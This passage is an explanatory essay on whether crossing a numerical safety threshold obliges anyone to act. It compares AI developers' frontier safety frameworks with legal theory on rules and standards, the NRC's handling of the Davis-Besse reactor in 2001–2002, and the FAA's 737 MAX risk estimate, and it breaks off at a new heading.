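# Whether Crossing a Numerical Safety Threshold Creates a Duty to Act: Engineering Codes, Court Rulings and AI Release Decisions

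## What a safety threshold says, and what kinds of duty it can create

A safety threshold is a stated value, or a described level, of something measurable at which a rule changes what people must do. Speed limits are examples, as are many of the limits on engineers, employers and food producers. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour (cited in Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*).

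Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now set thresholds of their own. They publish them in safety frameworks, which define levels that require new precautions and state what the company will do if a model reaches each one. These promises are usually called "if-then commitments," a term the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also uses. The first framework appeared in September 2023. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

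What the response is, and whether anybody can insist on it, varies a great deal from rule to rule. Five questions bring out the differences:

1. What quantity or ability does the rule concern?
2. Where does the limit lie, and does a number or a form of words mark it?
3. What must the responsible person or company do after a crossing?
4. Who may depart from that response, and on what grounds?
5. What follows if nobody acts?

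These questions have short answers for a motorway speed limit. The rule concerns speed, the limit is 120 kilometres per hour, a driver above it must slow down, an ambulance crew may be exempt, and the police can issue a fine. For AI thresholds, even the first question, what the rule concerns, is hard to answer.

### Numbers and descriptions

An AI threshold can concern compute, capability or risk. A compute threshold is a limit on the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) that a developer uses to train a model. A capability threshold describes an ability that calls for stronger safeguards once a model has it. Safeguards are any measures that lower the chance or size of harm, such as refusals, monitoring, access limits or security. A risk threshold is a limit on the probability and size of harm.

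Koessler and colleagues treat each of these quantities as a rough proxy for the next, because more training compute tends to produce a more capable model, and a more capable model tends to carry more risk. Compute is the easiest to measure and the least informative. Developers can forecast it early, so it is useful as a first filter, and the European Union's limit of 10^25 operations works this way. But a compute filter misses some dangerous models and catches some harmless ones. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body, notes that better algorithms may allow developers to build high-risk systems with less compute than experts once thought necessary.

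Risk is what ultimately matters, but nobody can yet estimate it well for AI. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a risk threshold might say that the likelihood of cybercriminals using a system to cause X amount of damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points. Aviation regulators can set such limits using accident data and well-understood failure modes. The Frontier Model Forum observes that AI has no comparable record. A firm limit on estimated risk also gives a company a reason to produce low estimates. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues therefore recommended using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and relying mainly on capability thresholds for release decisions.

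Compute thresholds are numbers, and risk thresholds usually are too, but capability thresholds are mostly written descriptions. Microsoft's framework rates a model "high" if it provides "a meaningful uplift" to an expert's ability to develop and deliver a novel chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threat. Microsoft says it uses words rather than numbers because the science of assessing these risks is young and needs flexibility. Two other developers, xAI and Magic, rely much more on benchmark scores. Some descriptions include a number. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which is met if the rate of progress doubles. Anthropic clarified the definition in April 2026 after readers said it could be clearer.

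A developer still needs tests to decide whether such a sentence has become true of a model, and someone must then judge what the numerical scores mean for the sentence. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) notes that many companies' frameworks compare a new model with existing AI models rather than with what people could do without AI, so the baseline rises as the models improve. It also notes that many frameworks don't specify the user. A model might automate an attack on a well-defended target when an expert uses it but fail when a novice does, and a threshold that describes only the attack doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

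### A score near the line

Even a plain number leaves room for dispute, because measurements are uncertain. Suppose a developer treats a capability as present once a model can solve 50% of all tasks of a certain kind. In a test of 20 such tasks, the model solves 9, or 45%. But 20 tasks are a small sample, and the same model might solve 7 or 12 of another 20.

Statisticians express this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval, a range from a method that would capture the true success rate about 95 times in 100 if the developer repeated the test many times. One common method, Wilson's, takes the observed share p, the number of tasks n and the constant z = 1.96:

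(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.45 and n = 20, the interval runs from about 26% to about 66%. The threshold of 50% lies inside it.

The interval extends both above and below 50%, so the same score and threshold can lead to opposite duties depending on the rule. If the rule requires action only when the evidence shows a crossing, the developer may carry on, because part of the interval lies below 50%. A cannot-rule-out rule treats a threshold as crossed unless the evidence shows that it was not. Under that rule the developer must act, since the interval also includes values above 50%.

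The two rules lead to different decisions over a wide range of scores. With 20 tasks, the model would have to solve at least 15 to show a crossing and at most 5 to rule one out, so the rules conflict for any score from 6 to 14. More testing narrows this range slowly. A model that kept solving 45% of its tasks would need to attempt roughly 385 of them before the developer could rule out a true rate of 50%. The choice of rule therefore determines who bears the burden of thin evidence. A rule that demands proof of crossing lets a developer with a small test proceed, while a cannot-rule-out rule gives that developer a strong reason to test more. The interval reflects only chance variation in which tasks were drawn. It doesn't account for whether the testers got the model's best performance out of it or chose tasks that match the danger.

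Companies have used both approaches. Amazon's framework promises safeguards "when evaluations demonstrate" that a model has crossed a threshold, so danger must be shown before the promise applies. By contrast, several developers announced in 2025 that they could not rule out a crossing on further evaluation, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

Real margins can be as small as the invented one. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article on Anthropic's doubling threshold, reports that METR used figures from Anthropic's unredacted risk report and arrived at a speed-up of 1.97, against the threshold of 2. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July 2026, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. In November Anthropic declared the threshold met, based on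 what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than what it had observed in current models. Such a forecast can make a duty arise earlier, but it is much harder for an outsider to check than a test score.

### Halting, mitigating and studying

Once somebody has accepted that a model or machine has crossed a threshold, the rule may impose a duty to halt. OpenAI's framework, for example, calls for halting further development when a model reaches its highest level of hacking ability, until the company has specified adequate safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026).

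A duty to mitigate allows an activity to continue only with added protection. For example, a 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, since replaced, allowed the company to deploy a model above a capability threshold if it had put the required safeguards in place and made a follow-up assessment.

A duty to study requires an investigation before anyone decides what to do. Anthropic once kept a list of capabilities that it thought "require significant investigation" and might need stronger safeguards (quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025). The company promised to keep assessing those capabilities and left the thresholds and safeguards for a later version of its policy.

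These duties can overlap. Meta's framework commits the company to stop development of a model at the framework's critical level if the risk "cannot be mitigated", so the duty to halt applies only when mitigation fails. A duty to study can also amount to a duty to halt if the activity may not continue in the meantime, as when an operator must investigate before restarting a machine. If the operator may investigate while the machine runs, the duty imposes little immediate burden, and perhaps none if there is no deadline.

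AI developers most often promise mitigation. METR's survey found measures for safer deployment in all twelve frameworks, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. The Frontier Model Forum starts with a weaker response. It defines thresholds as the point at which risks "warrant deeper inspection" and in some cases stronger safeguards, and its definition does not mention stopping.

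A rule-maker can also combine responses. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a company over a risk threshold might have to run further in-depth tests, or notify its board or a regulator, which could hold a veto. Alternatively, the rule-maker can set several thresholds. Many regulators use an action level, often below the legal limit, at which monitoring, protective steps or enforcement may begin.

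### Rules, standards and the room for judgment

Lawyers have long treated the question of how tightly a threshold binds the person in charge as a choice between rules and standards. In *Rules Versus Standards*, the legal economist Louis Kaplow (1992) distinguishes the two by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide the content of a rule, such as a speed limit of 100 kilometres per hour, before anybody acts. With a standard, such as "drive reasonably", a court or an official decides the content afterwards, while judging what a driver did. A rule typically takes more effort to create, since someone must work out the right number in advance, but a standard takes more effort to use, since every driver must guess what a court would accept and the court must then decide. Kaplow argues that if people can easily find out how a rule applies to what they plan to do, they are more likely to comply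 with it than with a standard whose content is decided only later. He treats the level of detail as a separate matter, because both rules and standards can be simple or complex.

Kaplow's point about the work needed to set a precise rule helps explain why AI developers prefer descriptions to numerical thresholds. A speed limit is worth that work because it applies to millions of journeys, whereas a developer makes only a handful of major release decisions a year. No one yet knows, also, which test score marks the start of real danger.

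The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer (1991) argues in *Rules and the Rule of Law* that a rule is a rule because it binds people even in cases where it serves its purpose badly. Schauer (2005), in *Rule-based decision-making in the development of legal institutions in political environments*, imagines a skilled driver in a well-maintained car who does 140 on a dry, empty Italian motorway on a Sunday morning. The limit of 120 exists for safety, and this driver is safe, but an officer who stops the car is unlikely to excuse the speeding for that reason. If officers could waive the limit whenever the driving seemed safe, it would be only a rule of thumb.

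By Schauer's test, a numerical threshold, however precise, is a rule only if the people in charge may not set it aside when they believe the danger is small. Koessler and colleagues recommend risk thresholds that should inform decisions without determining them, which makes them closer to rules of thumb. Schauer regards the range from rules of thumb to rules as a continuum. In between, for example, a manager might decide each case on its merits but count the value of having a rule that people keep as one of those merits.

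Rules and discretion both lead to mistakes. Schauer's safety inspector, bound by rules, cannot fine a factory that looks dangerous to her if it has broken no written rule, and sometimes must fine one that she considers generally safe. Some officials given discretion will misjudge cases because they lack experience, wisdom or time. Schauer thinks the better choice depends on the setting, but he warns that people overrate their own judgment, and points to research in which statistical methods predicted the dangerousness of past offenders more accurately than interviews by trained clinicians did. He also remarks that rules tend to appeal more to those who impose them than to those who must obey them. A company deciding whether its own model may be released is susceptible to the same overconfidence, and also has a financial stake in the decision.

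Many safety thresholds are hybrid standards, which fix a number but leave a defined part to professional judgment. A qualified person must then decide on evidence that no written rule fully settles, and is accountable for the decision. Koessler and colleagues report that British nuclear regulation treats a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as "unacceptable" and a risk below 1 in a million as "broadly acceptable". Between those limits, the operator must make the risk as low as reasonably practicable, which typically means reducing it until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The regulator sets both limits. Engineers argue for what counts as grossly disproportionate at a given plant, and the regulator accepts or rejects their case.

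Judgment can also enter when someone chooses the measurement, decides that a result counts as a crossing, or grants an exception. Courts often develop narrower rules for applying a vague standard, a practice known as "rulification". *Rules Against Rulification* (Coenen, 2014) discusses several cases in which the US Supreme Court has told lower courts not to do this. An AI developer does something similar when it attaches a cut-off score to a threshold described in words. The cut-off makes daily decisions easier, but the company may be able to change it without changing the published description.

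### Where a duty comes from

The consequences of failing to act depend on the source of the duty. A statute or regulation can set a threshold and a penalty for ignoring it. A licence lets an operator run a plant or fly an aircraft on stated conditions, and the regulator can suspend or withdraw it if the operator breaks them, even before any harm occurs. A professional code binds individual engineers, whatever their employer wants. Engineering codes commonly require members to put public safety first and to speak up when someone overrules them about a danger, and a professional body can discipline those who stay silent.

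Negligence law makes people liable for harm they cause by failing to take the care a reasonable person would have taken, whether or not anyone has set a threshold. A shopkeeper who sees oil on the floor and leaves it there will probably have to compensate a customer who slips. The customer must show that the shopkeeper owed them care, fell short of it and so caused the injury. In Kaplow's terms this is a standard, since the court decides only afterwards what reasonable care would have been. A crossed threshold serves as evidence in such a case. A company that set its own limit, saw a test result exceed it and carried on will struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen the danger. But a claim for compensation can be brought only after somebody has suffered harm.

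A company's published promise is, by itself, the weakest source of duty. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI promises to review a model's safety before it moves from research to internal use and from there to the public. OpenAI's own advisory group may review the resulting decisions, and a committee of its foundation's board may oversee them. A company that breaks such a promise may face claims from customers or investors it misled, but it can generally rewrite the promise. A statute can require compliance. California's Senate Bill 53 lets large AI developers define their own thresholds for catastrophic risk, but it requires them to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" the framework that contains those thresholds.

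## A nuclear reactor allowed to keep running: Davis-Besse, 2001–2002

By November 2001 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had drafted an order to shut the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio by the end of the year. Its staff suspected cracks and leaks in the tubes that pass through the reactor's lid, and one of their risk estimates was more than five times the level at which the agency normally refuses a change to a plant. The NRC dropped the order and let the plant run until 16 February 2002. Within three weeks of the shutdown, workers found that acid had eaten a pineapple-sized hole almost all the way through the lid.

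### A licence limit and a risk guideline

Every US power reactor has technical specifications, which are operating limits that form part of its licence. Federal regulations (10 CFR 50.36) require these to include limiting conditions for operation, which set the minimum equipment or performance needed to run the plant safely. If a plant fails to meet one, the operator must shut the reactor down or follow a remedy that the specifications allow, usually within a fixed number of hours.

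Davis-Besse's specifications set separate limits for different kinds of leak. If more than 1 US gallon of cooling water per minute escaped from unidentified places, the operator had to find and correct the source. But the specifications allowed no leakage through the pressure boundary, which consists of the reactor vessel, its lid, the tubes in the lid and the other metal parts that hold the cooling water in. An operator who found such a leak had to shut down the reactor within 36 hours, according to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a review of the case by the audit office of the US Congress.

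The duty to halt leaves the operator very little discretion. Under 10 CFR 50.54(x), a plant's crew may depart from the licence in an emergency if they must act immediately to protect the public and can see no adequate way to do so within the licence. A licensed senior operator must approve the departure. The exception is for dangers not foreseen in the licence, and a company can't use it to avoid the cost of a shutdown.

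Regulatory Guide 1.174 does a different job. The NRC issued it in 1998 to help its staff decide whether to approve changes to a plant's licence. The guide uses core-damage frequency, an estimate of how often, per year of operation, an accident would severely damage the nuclear fuel. Engineers calculate it by tracing the chains of failures that could lead to such an accident and combining the probabilities of each step. The guide then sorts proposed changes by how much they would add:

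- More than 10^-5 per reactor-year (1 in 100,000): the NRC would not normally approve the change.
- Between 10^-6 and 10^-5: the NRC will consider the change if the plant's total stays below about 10^-4.
- Less than 10^-6 (1 in a million): the NRC will generally consider the change without a calculation of the total, unless there are signs that the total is well above 10^-4.

Estimates of Davis-Besse's core-damage frequency ranged from 4 × 10^-5 to 6.6 × 10^-5 per year. At the lower estimate, a modification that added 5 × 10^-7 per year would fall in the lowest region. One that added 5 × 10^-6 would fall in the middle region, and the NRC could approve it after further analysis because the total would be only 4.5 × 10^-5. One that added 5 × 10^-5 would more than double the plant's core-damage frequency and fall in the highest region.

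Even then, the guide would not require a shutdown. Its boundaries are approximate, and added risk is only one of five principles that the staff must consider. The others are compliance with regulations, several independent layers of protection ("defence in depth"), adequate safety margins, and monitoring. GAO found no instructions in the guide on how to weigh these principles against each other or what to do if a plant failed some of them. In Schauer's terms, the guide is much closer to a rule of thumb than to a rule.

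### Seven more weeks

The cooling water at Davis-Besse contained boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. Sixty-nine tubes, called nozzles, passed through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Engineers had known for years that such nozzles could crack lengthwise, and the NRC had not considered this urgent. In spring 2001, however, inspectors at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found large cracks running around several nozzles. Such a crack can break a nozzle off. The pressure inside the vessel would then force the nozzle out, and cooling water would escape through the hole.

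In August the NRC issued a bulletin asking the operators of the most susceptible reactors to inspect their nozzles by 31 December, or to explain why they could safely wait. This was close to a duty to study, although the bulletin legally required only an answer. Operators could not inspect the nozzles while a reactor was running, so the study required a shutdown. Davis-Besse's operator, FirstEnergy, proposed to wait until the reactor shut down for refuelling at the end of March 2002.

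The NRC had trouble defending its deadline. Brian Sheron, the official who led the decision, told GAO's consultants that 31 December had no special significance and that the end of February or March would have done as well. The consultants, three professors of nuclear engineering, thought that the difficulty of defending the date had reversed the burden of proof. FirstEnergy should have had to show that waiting was safe, but the NRC's staff came to believe that they had to make the case for a shutdown.

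In mid-September the staff had concluded that the plant met only one of the guide's five principles, compliance with the inspection rules. Meeting those rules gave little reassurance, because they let inspectors leave the insulation on the lid, where it hid some of the nozzles. On 21 November the draft shutdown order went to the NRC's commissioners. At the end of the month, the agency told FirstEnergy about the order and asked whether it could do anything to make the order unnecessary.

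FirstEnergy replied the next day, offering to reduce the risk by bringing the refuelling shutdown forward to 16 February, lowering the reactor's operating temperature from 605 to 598 degrees Fahrenheit, and assigning an operator to start emergency cooling by hand if a nozzle broke off. One NRC official described the measures to GAO as "window dressing", because such a small drop in temperature would hardly slow a crack over seven weeks. The staff did value the dedicated operator, but they learned after approving the delay that this person would also have other duties.

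At a meeting on 28 November, Sheron asked his staff whether they could accept the February date, and three of them objected. He then asked whether anybody thought the plant was unsafe to operate until February. Nobody did, and the NRC accepted FirstEnergy's offer. An engineer with too little evidence to judge may refuse to endorse a date and still be unable to say that the plant is unsafe. By changing the question, Sheron moved from something like a cannot-rule-out rule to one that required proof of danger.

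### The hole in the lid

After the shutdown, FirstEnergy removed about 900 pounds of boric acid deposits from the lid and found three cracked nozzles. On 7 March it discovered a cavity beside one of them. Leaking acid had eaten through the lid's carbon steel, about 15 centimetres thick, and exposed a stainless steel lining about 5 millimetres thick. The lining was meant to resist corrosion, not to hold pressure, and it had bulged slightly and begun to crack. If it had burst and the backup systems had failed, the core would probably have melted.

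Estimates of how close the plant came to an accident differ widely. In May 2004 the NRC calculated that the lid could have held for another 2 to 13 months. But GAO's consultants reported two laboratory tests in which a spare lid with a similar cavity burst at 2,000 and 2,700 pounds per square inch, and the lower of those pressures is below the 2,185 at which Davis-Besse had been running.

Richard Meserve (2003), then the NRC's chairman, called it "Monday-morning quarterbacking" to judge the November decision by corrosion that nobody had known about. The staff had been assessing cracks, which turned out to be of the size and type they had predicted. In its comments on a draft of GAO's report, the NRC (2004) added that a shutdown on 31 December would have revealed the same hole. This is true, and most of the damage probably predated the decision. But running the reactor for seven more weeks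 still exposed the public to a risk that the staff had left out of their calculation.

The danger was also less surprising than Meserve's defence implies. In 1988 the NRC had written to operators about boric acid corrosion, and tests had shown that the acid could remove about four inches of steel in a year. At Davis-Besse, rust and boric acid had clogged the filters of the radiation monitors hundreds of times since 1998. According to a FirstEnergy official, an NRC inspector had seen photographs of rust-coloured deposits on the lid.

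A numerical limit helped to make these signs look harmless. After FirstEnergy repaired a faulty valve in 1999, unidentified leakage settled between 0.15 and 0.25 gallons per minute, compared with no more than about 0.06 in earlier years. GAO reports that the NRC did not pursue the increase aggressively because the rate was well below the limit of 1 gallon per minute. FirstEnergy later estimated that the nozzle beside the cavity had leaked 0.025 gallons per minute, one-fortieth of that limit, so the leaks that mattered most were too small to be caught by checking against it.

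### The disputed risk estimate

NRC staff estimated the frequency of a nozzle breaking off and causing a loss of cooling water at 2 × 10^-2 per year, or 1 in 50. For the chance that such an accident would damage the core, they used FirstEnergy's figure of 2.7 × 10^-3, or about 1 in 370. Multiplying the two gives 5.4 × 10^-5 per year, or about 1 in 18,500, well inside the guide's highest region.

Over seven weeks, about 0.13 of a year, the same risk amounts to a probability of 7 × 10^-6. The staff rounded this down to 5 × 10^-6, or 1 in 200,000.

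The estimated frequency of a broken nozzle was the weak point. FirstEnergy estimated 2.58 × 10^-3 per year, assuming that an earlier inspection would probably have revealed any cracks. The NRC did not count that inspection and arrived at 3.4 × 10^-2. An analyst then lowered the figure to 2 × 10^-2, calling it a "best estimate" with little further explanation. When GAO's consultants asked where the number had come from, NRC staff variously attributed it to FirstEnergy, its contractors and a national laboratory.

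| Calculation | Broken nozzle, per year | Added core-damage frequency, per year | Region of the guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| FirstEnergy | 2.58 × 10^-3 | 7.0 × 10^-6 | Middle |
| NRC before the adjustment | 3.4 × 10^-2 | 9.2 × 10^-5 | Highest |
| NRC after the adjustment | 2 × 10^-2 | 5.4 × 10^-5 | Highest |
| NRC, averaged over a year | 2 × 10^-2, for seven weeks only | 5 × 10^-6 | Middle |

The last row gives the NRC's response to GAO. The agency maintained that 5 × 10^-5 was only an intermediate step because it described the risk of running for a whole year, which nobody had proposed. Averaged over the year, with no added risk after the shutdown, the increase was 5 × 10^-6, which was within the guideline. The agency argued that without this averaging, seven weeks of operation would be rated as risky as twelve months.

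The NRC was right that a short exposure carries less total risk, but the seven-week probability already includes that reduction. The guide's limits are annual frequencies, written for changes to a licence, and GAO found no support in NRC guidance for averaging a temporary danger over a year. It also found no evidence that anyone at the agency had done so before February 2004, by which time GAO had challenged the estimate. The consultants compared the method to excusing someone who drives at 100 miles per hour a tenth of the time and keeps the car in a garage the rest, because the average speed is only 10 miles per hour. Under the NRC's method, a plant could run for a week at fifty times the guideline and still pass.

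Regulators need some way to judge risks that last only until a repair, as the US aviation regulator did when it let the Boeing 737 MAX keep flying in 2018. An NRC official pointed GAO to a guide on relaxing technical specifications, which gives a suggested maximum added probability of 5 × 10^-7. The NRC's figure was ten times that, but the agency replied that the guide concerned equipment out of service for a few hours. The nuclear industry's guidance would have allowed a figure that high only with measures to manage the risk. Under that guidance, the decision depended heavily on FirstEnergy's promised precautions, which the staff had not fully understood.

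All these comparisons treat the estimate as more exact than it was. The staff did not analyze its uncertainty, although they told the consultants they believed their results were accurate within a factor of two or three. If that is right, the annual frequency of 5.4 × 10^-5 stays above the guideline even when divided by three, and the averaged figure rises above it when multiplied by three. A cannot-rule-out rule would therefore have counted the guideline as crossed on either method. Both figures were also too low, because the calculation left out corrosion. It may also have overestimated how well emergency cooling would work. According to the advocacy group Public Citizen, the NRC issued a preliminary finding of "substantial safety significance" about defects in that system in July 2003.

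It is unclear how much the estimate influenced the decision. One official told GAO that he had relied largely on it, while another had ignored it and still recommended accepting the delay. A third had wanted the plant shut by the end of December because the data were too poor to show that the risk was low. Sheron called the estimate a "calibration point" that mattered little unless it was extreme. The NRC kept no record of the meeting at which it made the decision and took a year to send FirstEnergy a written explanation. GAO therefore said it could not judge whether the decision had been reasonable.

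In December 2002 the NRC's Inspector General, its internal watchdog, reported that the delay was "driven in large part by a desire to lessen the financial impact" on FirstEnergy, according to Meserve's reply, which quotes the finding. Meserve rejected it, saying that the agency considers costs only once it is satisfied about safety, and that the expert staff had unanimously found no safety concern serious enough to prevent the delay. The staff reached unanimity only after Sheron had changed the question. GAO found nothing in the agency's records to support or refute the charge about money. Meserve accepted that the staff should have documented their reasons sooner and made sure that they understood the company's precautions.

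### Whether either number required a halt

If anyone had confirmed a leak through the pressure boundary, the ban on such leaks would have required FirstEnergy to shut down the plant within 36 hours. The company would not have needed an estimate of core damage, and it could not have bargained for a later date. The duty fell directly on FirstEnergy, so the NRC would not have had to issue an order.

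The evidence for a leak was strong but indirect. All six other reactors by the same manufacturer had cracked and leaking nozzles. At five of them, inspectors had found 16 leaking nozzles in about 15 reactor-years, or roughly 1.1 per reactor per year. If leaks occur independently at that rate, the chance that Davis-Besse had developed none in the 19 months since its last refuelling was only about one in six. FirstEnergy's own analyses suggested between one and nine leaking nozzles, and one of its managers agreed that leakage was likely.

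The NRC lacked direct evidence of the nozzles' condition. FirstEnergy had documented its 1998 and 2000 inspections so badly that the agency did not count them. The company had also restarted the reactor in 2000 with boric acid still on the lid, although it had recorded the lid as cleaned. GAO called this a "Catch-22" because the NRC wanted proof before ordering a shutdown but could get that proof only by shutting the plant down.

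The Inspector General also criticised the agency for informally requiring "absolute proof" of a safety problem. Meserve answered that two possible grounds for an order had been confused. To enforce the ban on leaks, the NRC had to establish that the plant had a leak. But it could also close a plant if it lacked reasonable assurance that the public was safe. The draft order relied on this second ground, which did not require absolute proof. His answer shows that the NRC had the power to act, but that the decision rested on its managers' judgment. The Inspector General reported that the director of the reactor office had never intended to issue the order, because he thought he lacked a regulatory basis. Meserve replied that no senior colleague remembered him raising such doubts.

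The risk guideline had no provision for requiring a shutdown, however high the estimated risk. Under it, NRC staff should normally refuse a change to a licence if the result falls in the highest region, but FirstEnergy was not asking for a licence change. The NRC was using the guideline only because it had no guidance for deciding whether to order a shutdown. GAO recommended that the agency write some, specifying which factors to consider, how much weight to give each and what standard of evidence to apply. The NRC declined. It considered its existing rules sufficient in the vast majority of situations and preferred to leave unusual ones to its most senior managers.

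A well-justified inspection deadline might have worked better than either number. The consultants suggested that the NRC should have used risk analysis when it first chose the inspection date, so that it could have defended the date when FirstEnergy objected. Operators would then have had to shut down and inspect by that date whether or not anyone could prove a leak, though some plants with undamaged nozzles would have had to shut down early.

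### Penalties

The NRC was slow to punish FirstEnergy. In February 2003, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Damage* (2003), the agency was still assessing how serious the damage had been and investigating possible wilful violations. In 2005 it fined the company $5.45 million, the largest fine it had ever proposed. Most of the fine was for running the reactor with a leak through the pressure boundary, which NRC staff had felt unable to prove in November 2001. The rest was for giving the agency inaccurate and incomplete information.

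In January 2006 FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary agreed to pay a further $28 million to avoid prosecution. It accepted that the US Department of Justice could prove that employees had knowingly misled the NRC while arguing for the delay. Juries later convicted two former employees over false statements to the agency and acquitted a contractor. GAO reported that FirstEnergy spent $640 million on repairs, operations and replacement electricity during the two years the plant was closed. The fine and the settlement together came to about a twentieth of that amount.

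## An airliner kept in service: the Boeing 737 MAX risk estimate, 2018–2019

In December 2018, engineers at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimated that a fault in the Boeing 737 MAX would cause more than 15 further fatal crashes over the life of the fleet unless Boeing changed the plane's software. One MAX had already crashed in Indonesia that October. The FAA let the others keep flying while Boeing worked on the change, and on 10 March 2019 a second MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing all 157 people on board. The FAA's numbers were advisory, like the risk guideline at Davis-Besse.

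### Two ways of measuring risk

A new model must meet certification rules before it may carry passengers. When the FAA certified the MAX in 2017, 14 CFR 25.1309 required that any failure preventing continued safe flight and landing be "extremely improbable". The figure of one in a billion per flight-hour comes from FAA advice on how a manufacturer can show that a design complies. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* later amended the rules to standardise how manufacturers assess failures across an aircraft's systems.

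The FAA uses the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) to assess faults found in aircraft already in service. It published a draft of a new TARAM handbook in March 2025, according to *FAA Publishes Risk Assessment Guidance for Public Comment* (2025), a notice from MARPA, a trade association of parts makers. The 2011 edition was in force during the MAX crashes, and its guideline values may have differed from those in the draft.

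In the FAA's *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook*, the draft of 2025, the basic formula for a fault that occurs at a steady rate is:

expected deaths = F × U × N × T × CP × FIR × EO

- F is how often the fault occurs per flight-hour.
- U is the number of hours each aircraft flies per day, N the average number of aircraft and T the number of days. Multiplied together, they give the fleet's total flight-hours.
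- CP is the probability that the fault leads to a crash or another dangerous outcome.
- FIR, the fatal injury ratio, is the share of the people exposed who would die.
- EO is the number of people exposed, usually everybody on board.

The handbook gives the example of an invented airliner whose entertainment control units have short-circuited nine times in 8.64 million flight-hours. An average of 335 of these aircraft will each fly 2.1 hours a day for another 12,053 days, or about 8.5 million hours in all. Engineers should therefore expect roughly nine more short circuits. If one in 100 of them caused a crash that killed all 150 people on board, the expected number of deaths would be about 13.

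Engineers also calculate individual risk, the chance that a given passenger dies in an hour of flight. For this they multiply only F, CP and FIR, which in the example gives about 1 in 100 million. Individual risk does not depend on how many aircraft are flying, whereas the expected number of deaths grows with the fleet. The draft has guideline values for both:

| Decision | Measure | Guideline |
|---|---|---|
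| Is this a safety issue? | Deaths expected over the remaining life of the fleet | 3 |
| Is this a safety issue? | Individual risk per flight-hour | 10^-7 |
| Can the fix wait this long? | Deaths expected before the fix is complete | 3, or 1 for the first response after a catastrophic airline crash |
| Is urgent action needed? | Individual risk per flight-hour | 10^-6 |
| Should passenger flights stop? | Individual risk per flight-hour | 10^-5 |

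The hypothetical airliner's risk is far above the guideline for deaths but well below the guideline for individual risk. For aircraft carrying fewer than 150 people, engineers replace the number of deaths with a measure that does not depend on how many people are on board.

Even the last guideline in the table does not require anyone to stop flights. The FAA says the values are not "risk thresholds that limit or compel safety action". A review board of FAA officials decides what to do. Risk should be its main consideration, but it may also consider other factors and how much confidence the estimate deserves. The legal threshold for action is qualitative. Under 14 CFR part 39, the FAA issues an airworthiness directive, which operators must obey, when it finds an "unsafe condition" that is likely to exist in other aircraft of the same design.

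### The estimate after the Lion Air crash

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. One faulty sensor had wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, which was enough to make software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) push the nose down more than 20 times as the pilots fought it. Most MAX pilots had never heard of MCAS, because the FAA had approved Boeing's request to remove it from the flight crew manual, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

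On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency directive telling crews to use the existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser, a part of the tail that moves without the pilots' command. It listed nine possible signs of the problem. The directive did not mention MCAS, which FAA officials had deleted from a draft. Stephen Dickson, who became the agency's head in 2019, later wrote that an unfamiliar name could have confused crews in an emergency. But Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told the committee that the signs of an MCAS failure differed significantly from those of an ordinary runaway stabiliser, and that the long list would not help pilots tell which problem they had.

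FAA engineers prepared their risk estimate on 3 December, and a review board at the agency's Seattle office considered it eight days later. The engineers assumed a fleet of 4,800 aircraft with a life of 30 years, with the directive in force but no change to the software. They also assumed that one pilot in 100 would fail to respond correctly when MCAS activated wrongly. On these assumptions, they estimated more than 15 crashes and over 2,900 deaths, including some on the ground. The FAA expected Boeing's fix by July 2019.

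The FAA thus treated crossing the guideline as creating a duty to mitigate the risk. It relied on the directive to reduce the risk until new software could remove it. Ali Bahrami, the agency's head of safety, told the committee's staff that he believed officials had "used the process the right way", although he did not know the details of the estimate.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure described the estimate as one fatal crash every two years. That average applies to the whole projected fleet of 4,800 aircraft, but only 387 were flying by March 2019. The FAA's estimate of 15 crashes in 144,000 aircraft-years is about one per 9,600 aircraft-years. At that rate, if an average of 350 aircraft flew during the seven months until July, the chance of another crash before the fix was roughly one in 50, and the expected number of deaths was about four.

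Four deaths would be slightly above the draft handbook's usual guideline of 3 for the period before a fix, and well above the guideline of 1 that applies after a first catastrophic crash. The lifetime figure of 2,900 deaths was almost a thousand times the guideline for a safety issue. It showed that the MAX needed a fix, as the FAA had already accepted, but not how long the FAA could wait for one.

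If the 4,800 aircraft each flew eight hours a day for 30 years, they would fly about 420 million hours, and 15 crashes would amount to 3.6 × 10^-8 per flight-hour. That rate is 36 times the one-in-a-billion figure used in certification, but only about a third of the draft guideline for individual risk. A fault that just met the certification figure would still be expected to kill about 80 people over the life of such a large fleet. A fault can therefore pass one of these tests and fail another, so officials need to know which decision each number is meant to inform.

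### One pilot in 100

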